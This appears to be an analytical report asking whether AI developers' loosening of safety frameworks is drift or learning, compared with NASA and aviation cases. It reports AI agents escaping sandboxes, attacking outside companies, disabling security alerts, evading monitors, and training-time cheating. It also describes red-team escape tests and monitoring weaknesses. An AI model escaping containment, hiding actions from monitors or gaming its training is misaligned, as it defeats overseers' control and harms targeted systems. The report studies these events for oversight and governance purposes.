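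Anthropic treated its models' cheating as a fault and fixed the source, whereas NASA's reviewers responded to unexpected O-ring damage by calculating how much they could accept. Anthropic later tested whether the repairs mattered by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The result supports making the repairs, although a model trained on so many known flaws is an extreme comparison.

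The repairs were incomplete. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about an environment as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. If the reviewers had grown used to the warnings, this would be normalization of deviance in daily work, during an effort to raise standards. The security effort also overlooked tests run by outside companies, and Claude models broke into real systems during those tests.

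### Which training pauses have ended, and why

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on August 28, once new isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

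OpenAI kept the new monitoring after the two-week pause ended. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Because this expense is ongoing, it may be a better test of OpenAI's resolve than the pause. Dekker's account of drift predicts pressure to cut this kind of spending, because its cost is easier to see than its benefit.

OpenAI paused frontier model training again after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on September 20, and resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had used. It said it had found no way for agents to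 get online that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitoring detecting it.

Attacking its own defences was a sensible way for OpenAI to decide when to restart training, and much better than waiting for a quiet week. But "trivially" leaves open how hard a concealed escape would be, and OpenAI made the judgment itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this. Two days after training resumed, an agent inside OpenAI switched off alerts to the security team.

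After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside companies' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It restarted its own tests with a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and resumed the outside tests after asking testers to follow new rules. Testers should, for example, check that every task has a solution and let the model try to escape under supervision before the real test begins.

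Anthropic also paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. By August 31 it had resumed most RL training, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* considers this the pause that matters, but smaller than OpenAI's. Anthropic has since admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of such severe misalignment. It added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

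On September 28 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it never attacked the surrounding systems in a test based on the Hugging Face attack. Halting the successor's release was costly and counts in OpenAI's favour. It also suggests that a model passing a test based on the last incident is weak evidence of how the next model will behave.

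Meta's case is harder to assess. In August it disclosed that a Muse model had hacked another company during a misconfigured test. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned this while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present the delay favourably.

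### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and not a response to any incident. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models.

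Amodei's explanation is plausible, but Anthropic was also under heavy pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes several safety researchers breaking with the company, a coalition publicly stating that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer, and more than 100 people protesting outside its offices on the day of its stock market debut. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, the practice that the 14-day wait is meant to slow. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as the wait Anthropic has so far imposed on itself.

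The delay is a real setback for Anthropic, which is also moving more than 100 further employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so investors do not seem to have expected a large loss. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan describes a pause in the release of the next one, while Lotz and ABC News mention only a delay in training.

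Anthropic took this step nine months after removing its pause commitment, so it can evidently delay a model without such a commitment. But nobody outside the company can require an extension in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

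### What drift theory predicts

The table groups the cases by their main trigger, though several had more than one trigger. For instance, OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face attack when it slowed work on Astra.

| Trigger | Step | Main cost | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 safeguards | New filters and security | Yes, with a long gap for contractors |
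| Forecast | OpenAI, February 2026: "High" cyber rating | Extra safeguards | Yes; OpenAI says it strengthened them with each launch |
| Test result | OpenAI, July 2025: "High" biology rating | Extra safeguards | Yes; GPT-5 got the same rating |
| Test result | Anthropic, February 2026: discarded training | Three days of training | Single event |
| Test result | Anthropic, April 2026: frozen training environments | About a month | Freeze ended; new review stayed |
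| Test result | Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview withheld | Lost sales | Later models went on sale with filters |
| Test result | OpenAI, August–September 2026: "Critical" cyber rating | Delayed development | Access to advanced hacking functions still limited at launch |
| Test result | OpenAI, September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra halted | A lost launch | No reported end |
| Incident | OpenAI, July–August 2026: training paused | Delayed research | Most work resumed; monitoring stayed |
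| Incident | Anthropic, summer 2026: hacking tests and some training paused | Several weeks | Tests and most training resumed |
| Incident | OpenAI, September 2026: training paused | 11 days | Ended October 1 |
| Outside pressure, at least in part | Anthropic, November 2026: next model delayed | At least six weeks | Due for review in January |
| Unclear | Meta, by September 2026: Muse model delayed | A later launch | Unclear |

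Drift theory allows for standards to tighten after a shock and then loosen again, as they did at NASA after Challenger, so the pauses after incidents are compatible with both drift and learning. The earlier steps are stronger evidence against drift. In Vaughan's cycle, people come to accept an anomaly as normal when it doesn't lead to disaster, but here developers responded to worrying forecasts and test results by tightening their standards. These steps rule out the simplest version of the drift explanation, in which standards only fall.

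These cases are weaker evidence that developers will accept large losses. In most of the cases that began with a forecast or a test, the developer added safeguards and released the model anyway. Companies clearly gave up a general release only for Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra during a training pause that followed an incident. The list also probably favours developers, because they have good reason to publicize their caution and, as Zhu found, often describe their weakened commitments vaguely.

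Most of these measures are too recent to show whether they will last. NASA flew for more than 14 years after Challenger before it lost Columbia, whereas the oldest measure in the table is 18 months old. OpenAI has already said that Astra's safeguards will interrupt users more than it ultimately intends and that it will adjust them. The adjustment could be a justified correction of false alarms or the start of the loosening that drift theory predicts.

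In September, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic and then OpenAI offered outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, but this commitment may already have weakened. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises it but says that neither company has fully kept it, because protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and inconvenient. Drift can happen without bad faith, and he does not accuse either company of it.

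## How to tell drift from learning

A list of loosened rules cannot show whether a company loosened them through drift or calibrated learning. The two should differ in what prompts each change and in how the company treats unwelcome evidence. Outsiders can check some of this in published documents, and a board can check more because it can demand internal records.

### What prompts a revision

Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether a developer's revisions follow new safety information, such as a test result or an incident, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, such as a rival's launch, which would suggest drift. They also predict that clauses about competitors will become more entrenched under drift, and that developers will qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds under learning. Wording is a poorer guide than timing, because qualifying a threshold can also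 weaken it. Anthropic's July 2026 change to its research threshold, for example, was a qualification that made the threshold harder to reach.

Nobody seems to have published a study of the timing. Zhu coded the direction of each change and whether the developer disclosed it, but not what prompted it. Much of the material is ready, though, since Zhu released 43 framework texts along with the coding of every commitment. A researcher could build on it in four steps:

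1. Date each strengthened or weakened commitment as closely as possible.
2. List safety information by date and subject, noting whether it made the danger look larger or smaller.
3. List rivals' launches, framework changes and funding rounds in the same way, using coders who have not seen the revisions.
4. Check whether revisions follow either kind of event more often than randomly chosen dates do.

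The fourth step matters because competitors act often. If rivals make one notable move a month on average, at random times, about 86% of dates have such a move in the preceding 60 days, so most revisions would seem to be responses to competitors. A two-week window lowers the figure to 37%, but developers take much longer than that to draft a framework. Some Anthropic staff saw early discussions of version 3.0 a year before it appeared.

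A researcher would learn more by checking whether a change to a safeguard matches the evidence in subject and direction than by comparing dates alone. A developer that is learning can be expected to loosen a biology safeguard after reassuring evidence about biology. A developer under commercial pressure is more likely to loosen whichever safeguard takes the most time, whether or not there is reassuring evidence in that field.

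Some revisions will be hard to classify. A rival's release of a model that anyone can download is a competitive event, but it can also provide real information about how much risk another model would add. In Vaughan's cycle, people relax because nothing has gone wrong, which can happen without any rival. Coders would need a separate category for revisions that a developer justifies by its clean record.

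The sample is also small, because Zhu traced only twelve revisions. Even if coders could attribute each one to either safety information or competition, and the two were equally likely, at least ten would have to be attributed to the same cause before chance became an unlikely explanation. A company could also defeat the test by delaying a planned relaxation until a reassuring study appeared. Dated internal drafts would reveal this, but outsiders rarely see them.

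### Questions to ask about a relaxed rule

The table lists seven further tests. Published texts are enough for a rough answer to the first and third, but the others mostly need internal records.

| Test | Expected under drift | Expected under learning | Data needed | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do standards move both ways? | They loosen in quiet periods and tighten only after a shock | They also tighten on worrying forecasts and tests | Revisions, test results, incidents | Add many small promises while loosening an important one |
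| Did the reason come before the result? | The rule changes once a model comes close to it | The plan for the change is older than the test | Dated drafts and results | Write down many possible reasons in advance |
| Is there a condition for tightening again? | None, or one that is hard to detect | A measurable trigger | Text of the revision | Choose a trigger that its tests would miss |
| Who has the burden of proof? | Unresolved doubt leads to release | Unresolved doubt leads to delay or more safeguards | Minutes of close decisions | Record doubts as settled before the meeting |
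| Do staff reopen old anomalies when a similar one appears? | They cite the old case as a reason for less concern | They reconsider the old rating | Incident log with ratings | File the new case under another heading |
| Do exceptions expire? | Managers renew them routinely | They lapse unless someone makes a new case | Register of exceptions | Rewrite the rule so that nobody needs an exception |
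| Do reviewers with no stake agree? | They find the evidence too weak | They would have made the same change | Published reviews with full access | Pick the reviewers and narrow their questions |

Counting changes is the wrong way to test whether standards move both ways. The imaginary developer starts with a 5% estimate of the risk per release, as if it had seen one disaster in 20 releases. A clean release lowers its estimate to 4.8%, and a disaster raises it to 9.5%. If its beliefs are right, it has a 95% chance of lowering its estimate slightly and a 5% chance of raising it a lot. A well-calibrated developer would therefore relax its standards slightly many times in a row if no disaster occurred. A better test is whether the developer tightens its standards after bad news, and by how much. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI added before any known harm are better evidence on this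 point than any ratio of strengthened to weakened promises.

A developer could show that its reasons came before its results by writing down, before it tests a model, which rule it will adopt for each range of results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a similar exercise. Before Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with beginners produced its results, researchers asked 77 forecasters how each possible result would change their estimate of the risk of an outbreak. Writing down its rules in advance might have helped Anthropic avoid the doubt over its virology trial, where it moved the danger threshold after a model had come close to it.

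At organizations that keep good records, the history of exceptions and anomalies can help distinguish drift from learning. Lawrence Mulloy waived the booster constraint six times in a row, which would have failed the test on expiry by the second or third waiver. OpenAI's record on reopening anomalies is mixed. It explained its silence about the German wiki by saying that the case resembled known ones, but it went back over earlier alerts after the escape of September 2026.

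Agreement among outside reviewers is hard to interpret. METR's November review, for example, supports Anthropic on the level of risk but not on the warning threshold. Reviewers may also share the developer's assumptions, or have built their reputations on finding fault. A partial remedy is to show them the old and new rules without saying which is which, and ask which the evidence supports.

Reviewers also need a fixed standard to judge against. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer should state the probability and severity of harm it will accept, because anyone can then see when a new threshold permits more risk. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining such a tolerance. Seven scored zero on internal audit, so it is unclear who at those companies would gather the records that most of these tests require.

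### Leading indicators from aviation and the chemical industry

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, relaxed a safety rule in steps and built several of these tests into the process. American airlines could not normally fly twin-engine aircraft more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport. From 1985, they could go further under a closely monitored programme called ETOPS (FAA, 2003).

Each extension depended on how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Appendix K* requires 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world fleet. It normally allows at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.02 for flights up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 beyond that. An airline whose own rate rises above its limit has to review its operations for common causes.

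The regulator could learn from engine shutdowns without waiting for crashes. At the limit of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, 250,000 engine-hours would include 12 or 13 shutdowns, enough to estimate the rate roughly. By the rule of three, the same hours without a crash would show only that crashes happen less often than about once in 83,000 engine-hours. The people who extended the greasing interval at Alaska Airlines had no such running measure.

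Under ETOPS, experience with another aircraft may also count toward a new design's approval, but the new aircraft has to supply a significant portion of the experience itself. The FAA made an exception in 1994, when it set special conditions under which Boeing's 777 could get 180-minute approval together with its basic certificate, without the usual service record. It published the requirements that would replace the missing experience, so anyone who suspected drift could ask whether they were as demanding.

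An engine shutdown is a leading indicator, meaning a measure that changes before safety gets worse, whereas a count of accidents changes only afterwards. Britain's safety regulator recommends such measures to managers of hazardous plants in HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006). After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel told the company to track both kinds. An AI developer could track:

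- how long staff take to stop a run after an urgent alert
- what share of the planned tests staff ran on the final model and not on an earlier version
- how many exceptions are open, and how old they are
- how often staff later raise a severity rating that they had set too low.

OpenAI has published one such figure, for the training run it stopped in September 2026. A series would be far more informative. But while engineers know how an engine shutdown could lead to a crash, nobody knows how any of these measures relates to an AI catastrophe. The measures can show that a company is becoming less disciplined, but not how close it is to disaster.

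Companies can also improve an indicator without improving safety, for instance if staff report fewer of the anomalies they see. A company could guard against this by planting faults and counting how many its staff report. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an economic analysis of companies that sell AI systems, treats visible compliance, verifiable evidence and real reduction of harm as goals that a company may pursue separately. It favours independent audit rights but warns that they achieve little unless the auditors are truly independent and someone can impose credible penalties.

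### The direction of surprise

Another test is whether developers changed their standards in the direction that events justified. If dangerous abilities arrive earlier than a developer planned for, it has less time to build safeguards and good reason to doubt its other forecasts. A developer in that position that was learning accurately from the evidence should, over many revisions, have tightened its standards more than it loosened them.

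Forecasts from outside the companies suggest that progress has often been faster than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In 2026 its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. That expert had expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost at once. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

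The finding also holds outside those 15 problems. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants underestimated progress on four AI benchmarks. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in 2025. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

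People who already expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks and too high on one.

| What people forecast | Median forecast, or chance given | What happened | Compared with the forecast |
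|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems, best score in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey | Faster |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Achieved in July 2025 | Faster |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Faster |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
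| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Slower |
| Beginners with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Much less help |

Of the surprises in the table, hacking is the most directly relevant to safety frameworks, because developers set capability thresholds for it. The same 421 people gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar weapons to "High" in 2025, and it did. The change is weaker evidence of faster progress, because OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution.

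Faster progress in capability does not necessarily mean greater harm, as the last row of the table shows. Experts in the biosecurity study put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the top virologists. AI then matched them. But the models helped beginners with actual laboratory work far less than forecasters had predicted. Parry and colleagues report that 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Biology alone therefore produced a surprise in each direction, and a developer could reasonably tighten one rule and relax another.

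The forecasts that matter most are the developers' own, and these are mostly missing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that nearly all their panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. Progress that surprised the panel may have been roughly what those leaders expected. A company could exploit this by claiming, whatever happened, that it had foreseen it. But if it did expect such rapid progress, its first framework should have been strict enough for it, and the company can hardly say now that the pace made its promises impractical.

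A developer can also tighten its safeguards without revising its framework. When a model crosses a threshold sooner than planned, the existing text calls for stronger safeguards, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Anyone applying this test therefore has to look at the safeguards in use as well as the text. The text alone is modest evidence of drift, because most revisions loosened the frameworks during a period when AI often exceeded forecasts.

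### How far the evidence should move the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a finding should change someone's mind. The odds of drift after the finding equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if developers are drifting, divided by its probability if they are learning.

Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Suppose this pattern is 80% likely under drift and 50% likely under learning, because developers wrote over-strict first drafts and then corrected them. The finding then multiplies the odds of drift by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Someone who began at 50% should now put the probability of drift at about 62%, and someone who began at 20% should put it at about 29%.

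The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on the 50% figure. If first drafts were so strict that learning would produce mostly weakening revisions 75% of the time, the ratio is 1.07 and the finding is nearly worthless as evidence. If learning would do so only 20% of the time, the ratio is 4. Two people who accept Zhu's count can therefore disagree about how strongly it suggests drift, because they disagree about how well developers judged the risk when they wrote their first frameworks.

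Nine of the twelve revisions mostly weakened existing commitments. Only seven companies wrote the twelve, often in response to the same events and to one another, so the revisions are not independent evidence. If each were an independent trial with the same two probabilities, the ratio would be 1.6⁹ × 0.4³, or about 4.4, so the true figure should be lower than that.

A timing study could change the odds more than the count does. The table starts from even odds and uses invented probabilities for what such a study might find, given that most revisions were weakenings.

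| Evidence | Probability under drift | Probability under learning | Likelihood ratio | Chance of drift afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most revisions weaken commitments | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| In addition, most weakenings follow rivals' moves, with no matching safety evidence | 60% | 20% | 3 | 83% |
| Or the study finds no such pattern | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 44% |

Internal records could have a larger effect. Suppose the study found that weakenings follow rivals' moves, but one developer then produced a memo, dated before its tests, in which it had specified what result would justify relaxing a rule, and the result matched. If such a memo is 10% likely under drift and 60% likely under learning, it divides the odds of drift by six and lowers the chance of drift for that revision from 83% to 44%. The memo would be only weak evidence about the company's other revisions, since a developer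 can learn about biology while drifting on security.

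## What developers can do to prevent drift

Barkett and colleagues recommend measures against each of the four mechanisms of drift they describe, and other industries have tried several of these measures. They are sensible, but few have good evidence behind them.

### Authority to stop a release

Production pressure is hardest to resist when safety staff report to the people who have to ship the model. Barkett and colleagues therefore want safety staff to report through a separate chain and to be able to halt a release without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship.

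NASA tried something similar after Columbia. The accident board recommended an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, that would own the shuttle's technical requirements, grant all waivers to them and decide what counted as an anomaly. These were the decisions through which NASA had come to accept O-ring erosion and foam strikes. An outside task group accepted NASA's plan for the authority in 2005, although a good plan is little evidence of how the authority would work in practice. NASA soon revised the arrangement and delegated much of the authority to the directors of its space flight centers.

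In June 2006, before the second flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching because foam might come off parts of the fuel tank that engineers had not yet redesigned. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. This was much better than the Challenger teleconference because the objections reached the person who made the decision, although the two officials could not stop the launch.

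That shuttle landed safely, and NASA flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another. This is weak evidence that the reform worked. If the risk had stayed at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of flying all 22 safely.

OpenAI has the closest arrangement among AI developers. SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks* reported that OpenAI planned in 2023 for a Safety Advisory Group to review test results and present them to its leadership and board. Since 2024, a board committee has also had the power to delay releases. But in November 2026 OpenAI wrote only that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves unclear who chooses the decisions to review. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised concerns,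 and whether the committee had to intervene is not publicly known. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review and must approve some Risk Reports, but these are not general powers to stop a launch.

The main drawback of such an authority is unnecessary delay. Someone whose only job is to prevent harm gets no credit for a useful product, so they have a reason to say no too often. Formal independence is also not enough. The US aviation regulator relied on Boeing employees for much of the safety analysis of the 737 MAX, and its managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns about the certification.

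### Evidence of safety at every stage

Releasing a model in stages does little to prevent drift if moving to the next stage is the default. Barkett and colleagues point out that, like Thiokol's engineers, anyone who wants to stop then has to show that something is wrong. They recommend that developers advance only when they have positive evidence of safety.

Delaying a model's release when safety tests are inconclusive keeps some dangerous models from being released, but it also delays safe ones. Suppose a developer builds 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its tests flag five of the dangerous models, wrongly clear one and are inconclusive for four. They clear 60 of the safe models and are inconclusive for 30. If the developer releases models with inconclusive results, it releases five dangerous models and delays no safe ones. If it delays them instead, it releases one dangerous model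 and delays 30 safe ones. Delay is clearly better if a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, but it is hard to defend if the worst outcome is embarrassment. Better tests would lead to fewer mistakes under either rule.

Barkett and colleagues go too far in asking that the evidence for each new generation be independent of earlier deployments. A developer can reasonably use its record of releases, but it should have to show which parts of it still apply.

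A safety case requires the developer to argue in writing that a model is safe enough, so that others can challenge the argument. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer through alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines did not cover the use of finished models. They included practical steps, such as storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and pausing a run automatically after an alert. The automatic pause addresses a failure from earlier that month, when OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a run.

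OpenAI now requires a safety review before each new stage, and on November 30 it proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, starting with their ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued that common standards would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. This argument is a fair response to production pressure, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others to act.

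The usual objection to safety cases is that they can become paperwork, and this has happened with fatal results. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise when it should have tested that assumption.

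AI developers need someone to try to refute the argument in a safety case, because a reviewer who only checks that every section is complete would probably have passed the Nimrod safety case.

### Keeping the standard visible

People drift more easily when they compare each decision with the last one and forget the standard they started with. Several easy habits keep them aware of that standard.

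Developers can give every exception an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone argues for it again. Renewal can become routine, though, as it did with Lawrence Mulloy's six waivers of the booster constraint. It therefore needs a further condition, such as new evidence or approval by someone who did not grant the exception before. The Columbia board's proposal to move waiver decisions out of the shuttle program would have met the second condition. The drawback is that staff have to spend time on harmless exceptions. No AI developer seems to publish a register of its open exceptions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them sets expiry dates.

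Barkett and colleagues also recommend that managers answer safety objections in writing and that objections go up a reporting line that bypasses the managers under pressure. This addresses structural secrecy, because a written objection can reach the top intact. In all three accidents they studied, people had raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers had followed the proper processes in overruling them. The evidence for the remedy is indirect, because we can't test whether written replies would have changed those decisions.

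A court can also read a written objection. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as a culture that put growth and speed above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company's lawyers might well prefer that staff raise doubts aloud. Barkett and colleagues also suggest a reporting system modelled on American pilots' anonymous, no-fault system, which would partly avoid this problem because the reports do not single anyone out for blame.

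Zhu proposes an enumeration duty for changes to the safety framework itself, under which the developer would have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Neither California nor the European Union requires this. California requires a justification within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy both by describing broad themes.

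A redline, which marks every edit, gives readers most of what they need to see how a framework has changed. When Zhu traced Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history left two of them unclear. But the redline did not show the direction of two of the changes, and a developer could bury an important edit among hundreds of trivial ones. Developers also have to keep old versions available. Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so nobody can check that document's changelog against them. Listing the changes takes little work, since the people who revise a framework already have both texts, and it keeps an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its current promises from mistaking a weakened promise for the original.

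Developers can also decide in advance what evidence will change a standard. This is most useful if the evidence can tighten a rule as well as relax it, as with the engine-shutdown limits for twin-engine airliners. OpenAI's rule for the "Critical" cyber threshold worked this way when Astra's tests forced the company to slow development. Its November proposal is less balanced. According to Anews, the limits on how far AI may surpass people could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow, which are both reasons to raise the limits. A balanced version would also name results that would lower them, such as a finding that monitoring had become less reliable.

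A trigger also depends on who decides whether it has been met. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded in November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had not reached that conclusion, and METR's estimate was too uncertain to settle the matter. The policy would be harder to interpret loosely if it specified what Anthropic must do when an estimate's range includes values above and below the threshold.

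### Looking for failure

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed badly, and each member writes down how it happened. Barkett and colleagues recommend premortems as a remedy for false assurance, because people have to say which risks they have been accepting. Doubters can also speak more freely, since everyone has to describe a failure.

The experiments usually cited in support of premortems are those of Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), who asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or merely possible. People gave longer explanations, with more specific events in them, when they took the outcome as settled. Whether the event was past or future mattered little. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized premortems, later described the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.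 That overstates the result, because the experiments examined the kinds of reasons people gave, and a longer list of reasons is not necessarily more accurate.

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested premortems more directly. People evaluated a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than other methods did, including listing its pros and cons. This is useful evidence, but lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. None of these studies followed real projects to see whether premortems prevented failures. Since a premortem takes an hour or two, it is worth doing before a major release even on this evidence.

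AI developers do something similar to a premortem with their technical defences. OpenAI now has its strongest models continuously attack the systems that contain them, to test how the containment could fail. In a premortem, staff would also consider how the company's decisions could fail. They might imagine a disaster and explain how an alert had reached the on-call team two weeks earlier and gone no further.

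Some organizations seem to look for failure routinely. From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant in California, which all did dangerous work with few serious accidents. The researchers called them high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick and his colleagues later described a "preoccupation with failure" as one of the habits these organizations share. Staff treat a small error as a symptom of something wrong with the whole system, report it promptly and look for the cause. Under normalization, by contrast, people become less alarmed by an anomaly once they have seen it before.

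There are good reasons to doubt this research. The researchers chose organizations for their good records and looked for what they had in common, so they could not show that less reliable organizations lacked the same habits. A good record can also hide the kind of trouble that the theory says such organizations notice. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the American nuclear weapons system, whose safety record looked excellent, and found a history of close calls that the military had often failed to learn from.

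The comparison with AI is also loose. One proposed test counts an organization as highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. An aircraft carrier can reach that number through landings, and its crew learns at once whether each one went well. An AI developer has released a few dozen models and may wait months to learn about a failure. Routinely investigating small anomalies still makes sense for a developer. Anthropic did this when a model wrote odd notes to an imaginary reviewer, and it discarded three days of training because of them. But investigation takes researchers away from other work, and most odd behaviour will turn out to be harmless.

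### Outside evaluators

Outsiders can notice drift because they did not take part in the decisions that made an anomaly look normal. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they could follow the decisions behind a model, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

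A team from METR began receiving this access at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is harder to reconcile with independence. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have significant other business with the developer. METR accepts no payment, although developers give it computing credits and access to their models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in outside evaluation over five years.

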